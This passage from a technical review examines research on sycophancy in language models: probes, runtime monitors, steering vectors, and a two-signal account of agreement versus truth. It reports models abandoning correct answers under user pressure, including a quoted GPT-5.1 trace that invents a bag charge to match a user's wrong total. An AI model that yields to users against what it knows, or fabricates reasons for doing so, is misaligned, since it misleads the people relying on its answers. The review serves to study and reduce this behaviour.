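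Predicting r does not show that the model separately retains the correct answer. The network computes r from the preceding text, so its activations must contain much of the information. The regression shows only that this information is readable from a single layer at a single token. The ratio also doesn't show how probable the correct answer remains. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 give −1.1, but so do 0.05 and 0.15, where the model gives the correct answer very little probability and mostly favours some third option. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is easy to detect because the model must actively suppress what it knows. They don't test this, and the word "user" appears ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, so the two kinds of sentence also differ in subject.

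### Monitoring while the model writes

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, built a monitor that runs while the trace is still being written. It computes a sycophantic drift score between 0 and 1:

SDS = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and b come from a probe, and h is the average activation over the last few tokens before a sentence ends. The system therefore scores short stretches of text, although Duszenko and colleagues describe it as scoring single tokens. Whole traces proved hard to classify because neutral sentences far outnumber deferential ones. Hu and colleagues had another language model extract informative passages from the early, middle and late parts of traces, and used them to build 2,000 sycophantic and 2,000 non-sycophantic training examples. On similar examples held back for validation, monitors in the middle and later layers of Qwen3-4B were over 80%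 accurate.

One pattern described is "The user says C, so I will go with C", which a classifier given only the text could also catch. A trace that presents reasons for C without mentioning the user would be a harder test. The monitor's labels also concern deference, so a high score does not show whether the model still has the correct answer.

When the score is high, the system steers the model away from agreement. With this correction, the system ranked in the top two of five methods on 33 of 48 measures, and it gave the most correct answers under misleading hints in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. More correct answers did not always mean less sycophancy. Hu and colleagues report that when users suggested a wrong answer to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the system had the highest share of correct answers of the five methods (44%) but also the highest share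 of answers that matched the suggestion (14%).

### Whether agreement builds up in the text

A trace that ends in "Sydney" could have arisen in three ways. In a late override, the reasoning supports Canberra until the end, but the model answers "Sydney". In self-persuasion, the model is at first no more likely to answer "Sydney" than "Canberra", and each sentence it writes makes the next step towards Sydney more likely. In rationalisation, the model is already more likely to answer "Sydney" before it writes anything, and the text only supplies reasons.

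Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds gradually and that the prompt does not determine it. Their evidence is that probes were more accurate at the anchor than at the last token of the prompt. In the Llama model, accuracy rose from 55% to 73%, which supports their conclusion. In the smallest Qwen model, it rose from 68% to 77%, so about two thirds of the probe's advantage over chance at the anchor was already present before the reasoning began. They describe accuracies of 55% to 68% as close to chance, which is fair only at the lower end.

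The prompt could not have fully determined whether the models agreed, because they generate their words partly at random. The same prompt, with the same activations at its end, can lead to agreement in one run and a correct answer in the next. The prompt can set the initial probability of agreement, which then shifts with the words the model writes.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, to track which answer three open models favoured as they reasoned. They divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts. When a model gave in to the user only if it reasoned first, it initially favoured its neutral answer and then shifted towards the user's. When it gave in with or without reasoning, its preference for the user's answer grew during the trace. The researchers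 sorted the runs by final answer, which determined where each curve ended but not where it started. They also found that the last layers already favoured the user's answer at the first word of the output, which suggests some rationalisation. The neutral answer was not always correct, and the curves combine factual questions with matters of opinion, so they show that the models changed their answers but not necessarily that they lost something they knew.

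On balance, reasoning reduced sycophancy. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, Feng and colleagues found that reasoning reduced agreement with a user's wrong suggestion from 38% to 8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 51% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its agreement rose from 8% to 17%.

Resampling gives the best evidence against pure rationalisation. If the model had chosen Sydney from the start, continuations from any point should mostly have ended in Sydney, but in most of the sycophantic Llama traces they did not. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the trace, so the model could use most of the trace to justify a choice it had just made. Duszenko and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the anchors, and 41% were plausible but false reasoning, while 22% treated the user's suggestion as settled. These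 results best fit early self-persuasion followed by rationalisation.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its answers to questions about images. They selected questions on which the model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried. They then replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's claim in place, and had it produce only an answer. On mathematical problems, 79% of the sycophantic answers became correct. This shows that the model follows the reasoning it is given, but because that reasoning leads to the correct answer, it does not show that the model had retained the answer on its own.

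On yes/no questions about pathology images, only 31% became correct. The models may not have known these answers, although giving in with correct reasoning in view looks like an override. Without pressure, the three models in this experiment had answered 55% to 66% of the pathology questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%. By the earlier formula for lucky guesses, about half to four fifths of those correct answers were guesses.

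### Traces that reach the correct answer and then yield

Some traces contain the correct answer even though the model's final answer is wrong. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5.1, in which a shopper buys five apples and then three more, all at $2 each. The model adds $10 and $6 to get $16, but the user has suggested 19. The model then invents a charge for a shopping bag and answers 19.

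Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, measured how often this kind of split occurs. After a model answered correctly, they challenged it eight times in a row with doubts, appeals to experts or consensus, and wrong suggestions. A language model then read the reasoning trace for the first wrong reply, without seeing the question or the right answer, and recorded the answer the trace reached. The table shows how often that answer was correct, with the number of first wrong replies in brackets.

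| Model | General knowledge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 51% (67) | 50% (40) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13% (179) | 15% (82) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% (14) | 53% (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning within the reply | 19% (21) | 22% (9) |

On grade-school mathematics, the rate for Qwen3-32B with reasoning was 8 of 25 cases (32%). A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed on 86% of the traces labelled correct and found no clear conclusion in 13%.

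Reasoning changed the percentages mainly by removing failures in which the text was wrong too, although Li and colleagues say that it creates the gap between trace and answer. On the general knowledge questions, turning reasoning on cut the share of answers that the model eventually abandoned from 30% to 12%. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table shows that cases with a correct trace and a wrong answer rose from about 4% to 6% of questions, while the remaining cases fell from about 26% to 6%.

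The researchers also measured the probabilities of the option letters immediately after the trace. In 84% of the cases with a correct trace and a wrong answer, the correct letter was still the most probable, and its average probability was 0.82. Among the studies of written reasoning, this is the closest match to a model registering the correct answer and then overriding it, because the correct answer still leads when the reasoning ends. Part of the result could be due to chance, since random sampling would pick a different letter 18% of the time at a probability of 0.82, and the researchers had selected the cases in which that happened. They suggest that late attention to the user's letter changes the answer, because the effect was concentrated where the user had named a wrong option, but they did not test this by intervening on attention. The model's earlier correct answers were also in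 the conversation, so the trace could have repeated one of them.

Islam and colleagues found that sound reasoning followed by the user's wrong answer made up at most 0.5% of responses under pressure in their five models, or about 3% of the responses that adopted the user's answer. Different definitions probably account for much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Islam and colleagues' judges counted reasoning as sycophantic if it made a concession to the user at any point, whereas Li and colleagues' judge recorded only the answer that the trace finally reached. The GPT-5.1 trace contains all the arithmetic for 16, but it would count as sycophantic reasoning under Islam and colleagues' definition and as a trace that reached 19 under Li and colleagues'. A separate reasoning stage can't account for the difference between the studies, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2 had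 one and showed the same pattern.

Neither count isolates traces in which the model works out the correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. The closest figure comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that the most common flaw in sycophantic reasoning on factual questions was an abrupt switch to the user's answer at the end. But they grouped traces that had supported another answer with traces that had supported none, and only the first kind could show that the model had the correct answer before it adopted the user's.

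## Comparing agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones

Most of the experiments described so far involved users who were wrong. A signal that is active when a model accepts a false claim might be just as active when it accepts a true one, so researchers must compare the two cases to tell whether the signal is specific to sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this and concluded that models represent sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the others. If they are right, a developer could reduce sycophancy without making a model contradict users who are correct.

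### Four combinations of agreement and correctness

The researchers sorted replies by whether the model agreed with the user and whether the reply was correct. Besides sycophantic and genuine agreement, this gives correct disagreement, where the model answers "Canberra" to a user who says Sydney, and incorrect disagreement, where it answers "Sydney" to a user who says Canberra. They also added praise, such as "That was such an insightful question", to some replies, whether or not they agreed with the user.

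The comparison used nine datasets. The largest has 8,000 rows of simple arithmetic, such as 18 − 12. The other eight, with about 4,000 rows each, cover the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words (each with a negated version), comparisons of larger and smaller, common factual claims, and counterfactual claims. The knowledge check was stricter than in most studies. Given a neutral prompt, the model had to assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best one and give the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

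For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that did not. They scored each new reply by the dot product of its activations with the resulting direction. In Qwen3-30B, their main model, the AUROC for distinguishing sycophantic from genuine agreement was about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. In Llama-3.3-70B, the early layers mainly distinguish agreement from disagreement. In layers 5 to 20, the classifier identified 99.8% of disagreements but labelled only 53% of the agreeing replies correctly as sycophantic or genuine. In layers 65 to 80, it labelled 93% of the agreeing replies correctly.

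The angle between the two agreement directions also changes with depth. In Qwen3-30B, their cosine is about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25. The directions move closer together again from layer 35. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, show the same general pattern. The praise direction separates replies with and without praise by layer 8, and its cosine with each agreement direction stays below 0.2 throughout.

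The researchers made all the "sycophantic praise" excessive, for example by introducing the user as a mathematics professor and then calling a question about subtraction insightful. They had no deserved praise to compare it with, so the experiment shows that praise and agreement have different signals, but not that the network represents the praise as undeserved.

A more serious concern is that the sycophantic replies used to compute the directions must be mostly text that the researchers supplied, since Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions without steering. The activations show how the network processes "I think 18 − 12 = 5" once it is in the model's turn. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions computed at the final token gave an AUROC of 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for common claims, but directions computed two tokens earlier gave only 0.68 and 0.56. The signal becomes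 clear only when the reply is complete, so it may mark a false sentence that the network has just processed rather than lead the model to defer.

### A simpler model with two signals

A separate representation of sycophantic agreement suggests a feature that is active in those replies and nowhere else. The published geometry does not require such a feature. The following model is only an illustration, not something that Vennemeyer and colleagues propose. Suppose the network has an agreement signal, a, and a truth signal, t, at right angles to each other, and that each reply's activation is the sum of the two plus a common average, m:

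| | Correct reply | Incorrect reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement: m + a + t | Sycophantic agreement: m + a − t |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement: m − a + t | Incorrect disagreement: m − a − t |

If the four cells contain equal numbers of replies, the direction for sycophantic agreement is its own average minus the average of the other three cells:

w_syc = (m + a − t) − [m + (−a + t)/3] = (4/3)(a − t)

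The same calculation for genuine agreement gives w_gen = (4/3)(a + t). The cosine between them is

cos(w_syc, w_gen) = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

The cosine is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak and 0 when the two signals are equally strong. Equal cells are a reasonable assumption, since the Llama-3.3-70B results cover 10,000 replies of each kind of agreement and 20,000 disagreements. Solving the formula for the relative strength of the truth signal in Qwen3-30B gives:

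| Layer | Reported cosine | Implied strength of t relative to a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 0.99 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.07 | 93% |

In the middle layers of this model, the truth signal t grows until it is about as strong as the agreement signal a, which separates the two directions without any new feature appearing. This growth also explains the classification results. A classifier can easily detect agreement from the start because a is strong, but it cannot tell sycophantic from genuine agreement until t has grown, because they differ only in t. The formula is the same whether t represents the truth of the reply or of the user's claim.

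The cosine cannot confirm the two-signal model either, because any two directions of equal length can be written as a − t and a + t, with a and t at right angles. A better test would use the disagreements. Researchers could take the direction that leads from sycophantic to genuine agreement and use it to score replies that disagree with the user:

- If correct disagreements score higher, the direction tracks the truth of the reply.
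- If incorrect disagreements score higher, it tracks the truth of the user's claim, since the user was right in those cases.
- If there is no difference, the direction is probably specific to agreement, as a dedicated sycophancy feature would be.

The published classification results combine the two kinds of disagreement, so they do not provide this test.

The formula applies to directions from a single dataset, but the cosines in the table compare principal components across all nine. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues stacked the nine directions and took their main component, which is roughly what they have in common. This could hide differences between datasets. If each dataset had its own truth signal, as strong as the shared agreement signal but at right angles to the other eight truth signals, combining the datasets would reduce the truth signal to a third of the strength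 of the agreement signal, and the cosine would be 0.8. The reported cosine is 0.07, which suggests that whatever separates the two directions is largely shared between arithmetic, cities and translation. Within single datasets, the cosine also falls below 0.2 in the middle layers, so by the formula, t is at least 82% as strong as a.

A shared truth signal is less surprising because Vennemeyer and colleagues adapted eight of their datasets from true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark had used to find truth directions. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transfer well between ordinary kinds of statement but not to replies in which a model has itself given in to an expert. In the Vennemeyer datasets, t is probably the ordinary truth signal, and it could be much weaker when a model becomes sycophantic without supplied text.

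Ying and colleagues also give a reason not to rely too heavily on cosines. Across pairs of their probes, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. They got 98% with a version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each dimension:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but fewer than 100 account for most of the variation in these data. Two directions can be almost at right angles and still rank examples similarly if they differ mainly in dimensions where the activations barely vary. Vennemeyer and colleagues report the ordinary cosine.

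### Steering from the floor and the ceiling

Directions that differ geometrically may still have the same effects. *Gotta Catch them all*, for example, found a kind of sycophancy with a highly concentrated representation but no dedicated set of attention heads. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered three models with each direction and measured how often each behaviour occurred. They added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise, and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

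| Model | Direction | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
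| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The starting rates make it hard to tell whether these figures are evidence of independence. Half of the users' claims were true and the models knew the answers, so an unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement made up about 50% of all replies, the highest rate possible, and sycophantic agreement made up about 0%. Anything that made the model more or less agreeable could therefore change only one of the two rates, either by raising sycophantic agreement or by lowering genuine agreement.

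A single agreement signal could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the claims are false, the log-odds of agreeing are −6 for false claims and +6 for true ones, and steering adds 5 to both. Agreement with false claims then rises from 0.2% to 27%, and agreement with true claims rises from 99.8% to almost 100%. As a share of all replies, sycophantic agreement rises by 13 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Subtracting 5 instead lowers genuine agreement by 13 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.1. The intervention seems highly selective in both cases, although it shifts the log-odds equally for true and false claims.

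The experiment does rule out some other explanations, including that the sycophantic direction simply makes the model say false things. If it did, genuine agreement would have fallen when the researchers added the direction, because the model would have started to contradict users who were right, which it rarely did.

In the two-signal model, selective steering would be possible even without a floor or ceiling. Agreeing with a false claim means moving along a − t, and agreeing with a true one means moving along a + t. If later layers respond in proportion to movement along these directions, adding a − t shifts the preference for agreeing with false claims in proportion to |a|² + |t|², and the preference for agreeing with true claims in proportion to |a|² − |t|². The ratio of the unwanted effect to the intended one is the cosine from the earlier formula. At a cosine of 0.07, steering should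 be quite selective even if no feature is reserved for sycophancy.

### Harder questions and removed subspaces

Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the steering on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that invites common misconceptions. In one example, a user asks what lies underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. The unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, so sycophantic agreement could move in either direction:

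| Steering | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic direction subtracted | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Sycophantic direction added | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Genuine direction subtracted | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Genuine direction added | 50.7% | 9.1% |

This solves the problem for false claims, but agreement with true ones is now only 6.2%, which cannot fall by many percentage points, so odds are a fairer comparison. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered the odds of agreeing with a false claim by about 17% and the odds of agreeing with a true one by about 3%. Adding the genuine direction raised the odds for true claims by about 51% and for false claims by 4%. The steering was still selective when measured by odds, which makes these results more convincing than those from the controlled datasets.

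The effects are small, however. Even at a steering strength of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiments, subtracting the sycophantic direction changed the rate by 4.5 percentage points, or about 110 of 2,451 replies. The 3% figure for true claims comes from a change of about five replies, so it is very uncertain. The researchers also did not check what the models knew in this test, and some of the agreement with misinformation probably came from models that shared the misconception.

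Another benchmark, SYCON-Bench, tests whether a model challenges a false assumption as the user presses it over several turns. Adding the sycophantic direction made Qwen3-30B first fail to challenge the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, while adding the genuine direction made this happen 0.02 turns earlier. The directions differed little in their effect on the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one. Every assumption in the benchmark is false, so it cannot test whether the sycophantic direction also changes agreement with users who are right.

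As a further control, the researchers removed the other behaviours' directions from the activations. Removing the subspace for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect in the first ten layers but not in later ones, and steering stayed selective after a similar removal. A two-signal model predicts a similar result. Removing the direction of a + t from a − t leaves 1 − cos² of the squared length of a − t, where cos is the cosine between the two vectors. That is 2% when the cosine is 0.99 and over 99% when it is 0.07.

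The test was harder to pass than that calculation suggests because the subspace contained the genuine-agreement directions from all nine datasets. If these directions mixed the same a and t in different proportions, they would span both signals, and removing them would erase sycophantic agreement too. But sycophantic agreement remained detectable in later layers. Perhaps the proportions were nearly the same in every dataset, or each dataset also had its own truth signal, which would fit Ying and colleagues' evidence that general and specific truth directions coexist. A dedicated sycophancy feature would also explain the result. The removal test does not show what the simplest two-signal model is missing, but it is the best published evidence that the model is incomplete.

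### Agreement with both sides of a question

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested whether intervening with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also reduces agreement with true statements. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 25 topics, each with two opposite claims, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". The prompt told the model it was a friend in a casual conversation, stated the user's view, and asked whether the model agreed. Buchan ran each prompt 20 times and classified a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

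Seven topics met this standard. Six were matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, and the seventh was whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. On the six topics with a clear scientific answer, the model agreed with the false side at most 6% of the time. The study therefore contains almost no sycophancy in which the model accepts a false claim against its own knowledge. It compares agreement on matters of taste with agreement on facts. Testing both sides was still useful, because the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, which might look like sycophancy, but only 16% of the time that films are better than books.

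The steering direction was the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones, computed at layer 8 on a training set that mixed matters of opinion with matters of fact. Adding it at twice its normal length reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, from 96%, and by 20% when all six factual topics were included. The model agreed less often that vaccines do not cause autism or that the moon landing was real. A test that used only false claims about each factual topic would have missed this drop, because agreement with those claims was already near zero.

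Buchan then looked for a difference between sycophantic and factual agreement in the activations. The study used principal components to find a ten-dimensional subspace for each, and measured how much the two overlapped on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.153, compared with 0.317 for random divisions of the same activations. Yet the steering direction lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one. Buchan concludes that the two kinds of agreement can be told apart in the activations, but that this distinction cannot be used, at least with this method, to change one kind alone.

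We would expect the equal overlap under the two-signal model. Subtracting agreement from disagreement gives a direction close to −a, which is equally aligned with a + t and a − t. The match is only approximate because Buchan's subspaces describe variation within each kind of agreement, not the difference between averages.

The evidence for separate subspaces is weaker. The 54 activations for factual agreement came from just six prompts, and those for sycophantic agreement came from prompts about pets, seasons and other matters of taste. The study recorded activations before the model wrote anything, so repeated runs of one prompt should give the same values. The 54 activations would then include at most six distinct points, which can vary in at most five directions. Prompts about different subjects would also probably occupy different subspaces even if the network did not distinguish kinds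 of agreement. Random divisions that kept each topic's prompts together would have been a better comparison.

Buchan is puzzled that one direction affected the two kinds of agreement so differently when their starting rates were similar. Rates near 100% can hide large differences in how firmly the model agrees. If the log-odds of agreeing are 3 for cats and 8 for the shape of the Earth, the model agrees 95% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. Subtracting 5 from both lowers agreement to 12% for cats and 95% for the Earth, relative reductions of 87% and 5%.

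The study's figures partly support this explanation. Only one of the six true statements, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, had an agreement rate near the middle of the scale before steering. The published averages imply that steering lowered agreement with it from 55% to about 20%, a much larger drop than the average for the other five. Comparing the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" before steering would show how much remains unexplained.

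The wording of the prompt affected agreement as much as the steering did. Removing the instruction to be a friend reduced agreement on three of the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%. Without that instruction, half-strength steering reduced agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with 97% under the friendly prompt. Testing the steering only in friendly conversations would therefore have underestimated how much it reduces agreement with true statements.

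### Facts and opinions under pushback

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) examined whether language models represent giving in on facts and giving in on opinions in the same way. They used another language model to help write 3,000 conversations of each type. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant takes a neutral position. The user then pushes back with a phrase such as "That's completely incorrect", and the model under study writes the next reply. A judge model labelled these replies, and the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of each type for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B.

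The results differed between the two models. The table compares how well each probe or steering direction worked on the type of conversation used to build it and on the other type.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe: AUROC on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe: AUROC on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Range of factual sycophancy when steered with the factual / opinion direction | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
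| Range of opinion sycophancy when steered with the opinion / factual direction | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | +0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, either direction works about equally well on both types of conversation. In Llama, the directions are nearly at right angles and transfer poorly, so Baez and colleagues used separate directions to improve steering. The lowest sycophancy rates they reached this way without spoiling too many replies were 9% for facts and 7% for opinions, compared with 11% and 14% using one combined direction.

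Wording may explain part of the probes' success. A classifier given only the text of the replies had an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, almost the same as the probes. The gap between the classifier and the probes was larger for Llama, where the classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84. Replies such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" are easy to recognise without looking inside the network. If Llama's apologies use different words for facts and opinions, the probes could transfer poorly for that reason alone, although the steering results suggest that the difference also affects behaviour.

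The researchers also trained probes to separate factual from opinion conversations. The probes were almost perfect on sycophantic replies, with an AUROC of 1.00, and just as good on replies in which the model had not given in. The model's internal representations of the two types of conversation therefore differ whether or not it is sycophantic, which strengthens the concern that Buchan's subspaces reflect the subject of the prompts.

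In the study's factual examples, the user is always wrong, so there is no genuine agreement to compare with. Every reply that gives in to the user also endorses a falsehood, and the resulting direction therefore reflects both. The researchers wrote the assistant's correction themselves and did not use a neutral question to check whether the model knew the fact, so the model may have abandoned a correction it could not have produced on its own.

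The two-signal model gives a clear prediction for this experiment. The direction for facts should be a − t. For opinions, which have no right answer, it should be a. Their cosine would then be

|a| / √(|a|² + |t|²)

This fits Gemma if the truth signal is about 65% as strong as the agreement signal. It cannot fit Llama, because it predicts a positive cosine however strong the truth signal is, and Llama's cosine is not positive. At the layer used for steering, Llama must therefore have different agreement signals for facts and opinions, or the directions must include other differences between the conversations. In both cases, "agreement" is not a single signal that works the same way in every setting.

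Pandey found that an opinion direction is nearly at right angles to the factual one. This differs from the Llama result, though the two may look alike, because Pandey's factual direction comes from comparing false claims with true ones. In the two-signal model that direction is t, which should be at right angles to a signal for agreeing with opinions.

### What each comparison isolates

The three studies use the word "sycophancy" for directions that they obtained by subtracting different things:

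| Study | Groups compared | Direction in the two-signal model | Activations from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement with false claims, against all other replies | a − t | The end of mostly supplied replies |
| Buchan | Disagreement, against agreement, on a mix of opinions and facts | About −a | The last token before the model's reply |
| Baez and colleagues, facts | Giving in on a false claim, against standing firm | a − t | The end of the model's own reply |
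| Baez and colleagues, opinions | Endorsing an opinion, against staying neutral | a | The end of the model's own reply |

All three studies found that activations can distinguish different kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that steering hardly affects agreement with true claims, whereas Buchan reports a substantial effect. Much of this conflict comes from how the directions are defined. A direction that contrasts false claims with true ones can cancel its own effect on genuine agreement, but one that contrasts agreement with disagreement cannot. The starting rates also made Vennemeyer and colleagues' result look cleaner, and uneven firmness probably made Buchan's look more puzzling.

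Two studies appear to conflict over how similar models are. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same structure in every model they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, while Baez and colleagues found that this model differs from Gemma. Both findings could be true if Llama has one agreement signal for factual subjects such as arithmetic and geography and another for matters of taste. All nine of Vennemeyer and colleagues' datasets concern questions with a right answer, and Llama's directions failed to transfer between facts and opinions.

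None of the three studies settles how truth and deference combine when a model yields. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found that steering Gemma 3 along a truthful direction improved its accuracy but did little to stop it changing answers under pushback. That is hard to explain if the truth signal alone separates sycophantic from genuine agreement. Part of the deference signal might come from the early heads that carry a stated opinion. Chen and colleagues found that these heads are distinct from the ones that retrieve answers, but tested them only on false opinions.

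The sycophantic examples that Ying and colleagues collected would allow a more direct test. The model agrees with the expert in both replies of each pair. Adding cases in which it disagreed, both rightly and wrongly, would cover all four combinations of agreement or disagreement with true or false claims, using replies the model generated itself. Researchers could then check whether the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement also appears when the model disagrees.

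## Steering experiments and their side effects

If unwanted deference has its own cause inside the network, suppressing that cause should make a model agree less with false claims and change little else. The model should still agree with users who are right, accept valid corrections, stay warm, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers need to measure these other behaviours to rule out a general push towards disagreement, which would also reduce agreement with false claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions largely passed this test on true claims, but Buchan's did not.

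*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses only questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally. It then adds unsupported pressure from a user, a passage that supports a different answer, or both. Pressure doesn't change the target answer, but when there is a passage, its answer becomes the target. A model counts as sycophantic if it gives the user's answer when the target is different, and as stubborn if it keeps its original answer when the passage supports a different one. An intervention that made a model ignore everything except the question would therefore eliminate sycophancy but make the model completely stubborn. However, the passages are deliberately counterfactual, so a model that rejects a passage because it is false also counts as stubborn.

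### Contrastive activation addition and persona vectors

Most of these experiments descend from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed on two chat models. They took questions with two options, one of which agreed with the user, and made two copies of each that differed only in the answer letter at the end. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at that letter:

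v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, sycophantic answer) − a(question, other answer)]

During generation, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every position after the user's prompt (h′ = h + αv). A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative α less so. In Llama 2 13B Chat, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic option from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. In the 7B model, the probability likewise fell from 0.69 to 0.54 with subtraction and to 0.62 with addition. GPT-4's sycophancy scores for open-ended answers moved in the expected directions, but they were only 0.26 out of 10 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without it and 1.26 with it added. The vector therefore did not reliably control sycophancy, even on the kind of question used to build it. Those questions came from datasets about political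 views and opinions on language research, so they hardly test agreement with false claims.

Panickssery and colleagues also tested the model's general knowledge on MMLU questions cut down to two options. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model lost more than a third of its margin over chance, though they consider the effect minor. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the same subtraction raised the score from 0.60 to 0.62.

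CAA causes some side effects because it makes the same change to the model's activations in every reply. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows. When CAA is used to reduce deference, a reply that contains none gets the same subtraction as one that contains a lot.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the extraction of persona vectors. Their system starts from a written description of a trait, generates responses that do and do not show it, filters them, and takes the difference in activations between the two sets. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can subtract the vector while the model generates text. They can also add it during fine-tuning, so that fitting the training data depends less on the model acquiring the trait.

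The effect of a steering vector built from a description of sycophancy depends on that description. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy as satisfying users "by emphasizing praise and agreement". Vennemeyer and colleagues found different directions for praise and agreement, so a vector built from this description probably mixes the two. Subtracting it could make a model less encouraging as well as less likely to accept errors.

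### Steering a few attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares steering at different places in the network. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then pushed back on the answers. They trained probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it kept one. In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. The probes were highly accurate on only a small group of attention heads, in the middle layers.

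They then used each probe's weights w as a steering direction:

h′ = h + ασ w/‖w‖

Here σ is a scale factor. The table shows how often pushback made each model abandon a correct answer.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe directions in selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
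| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

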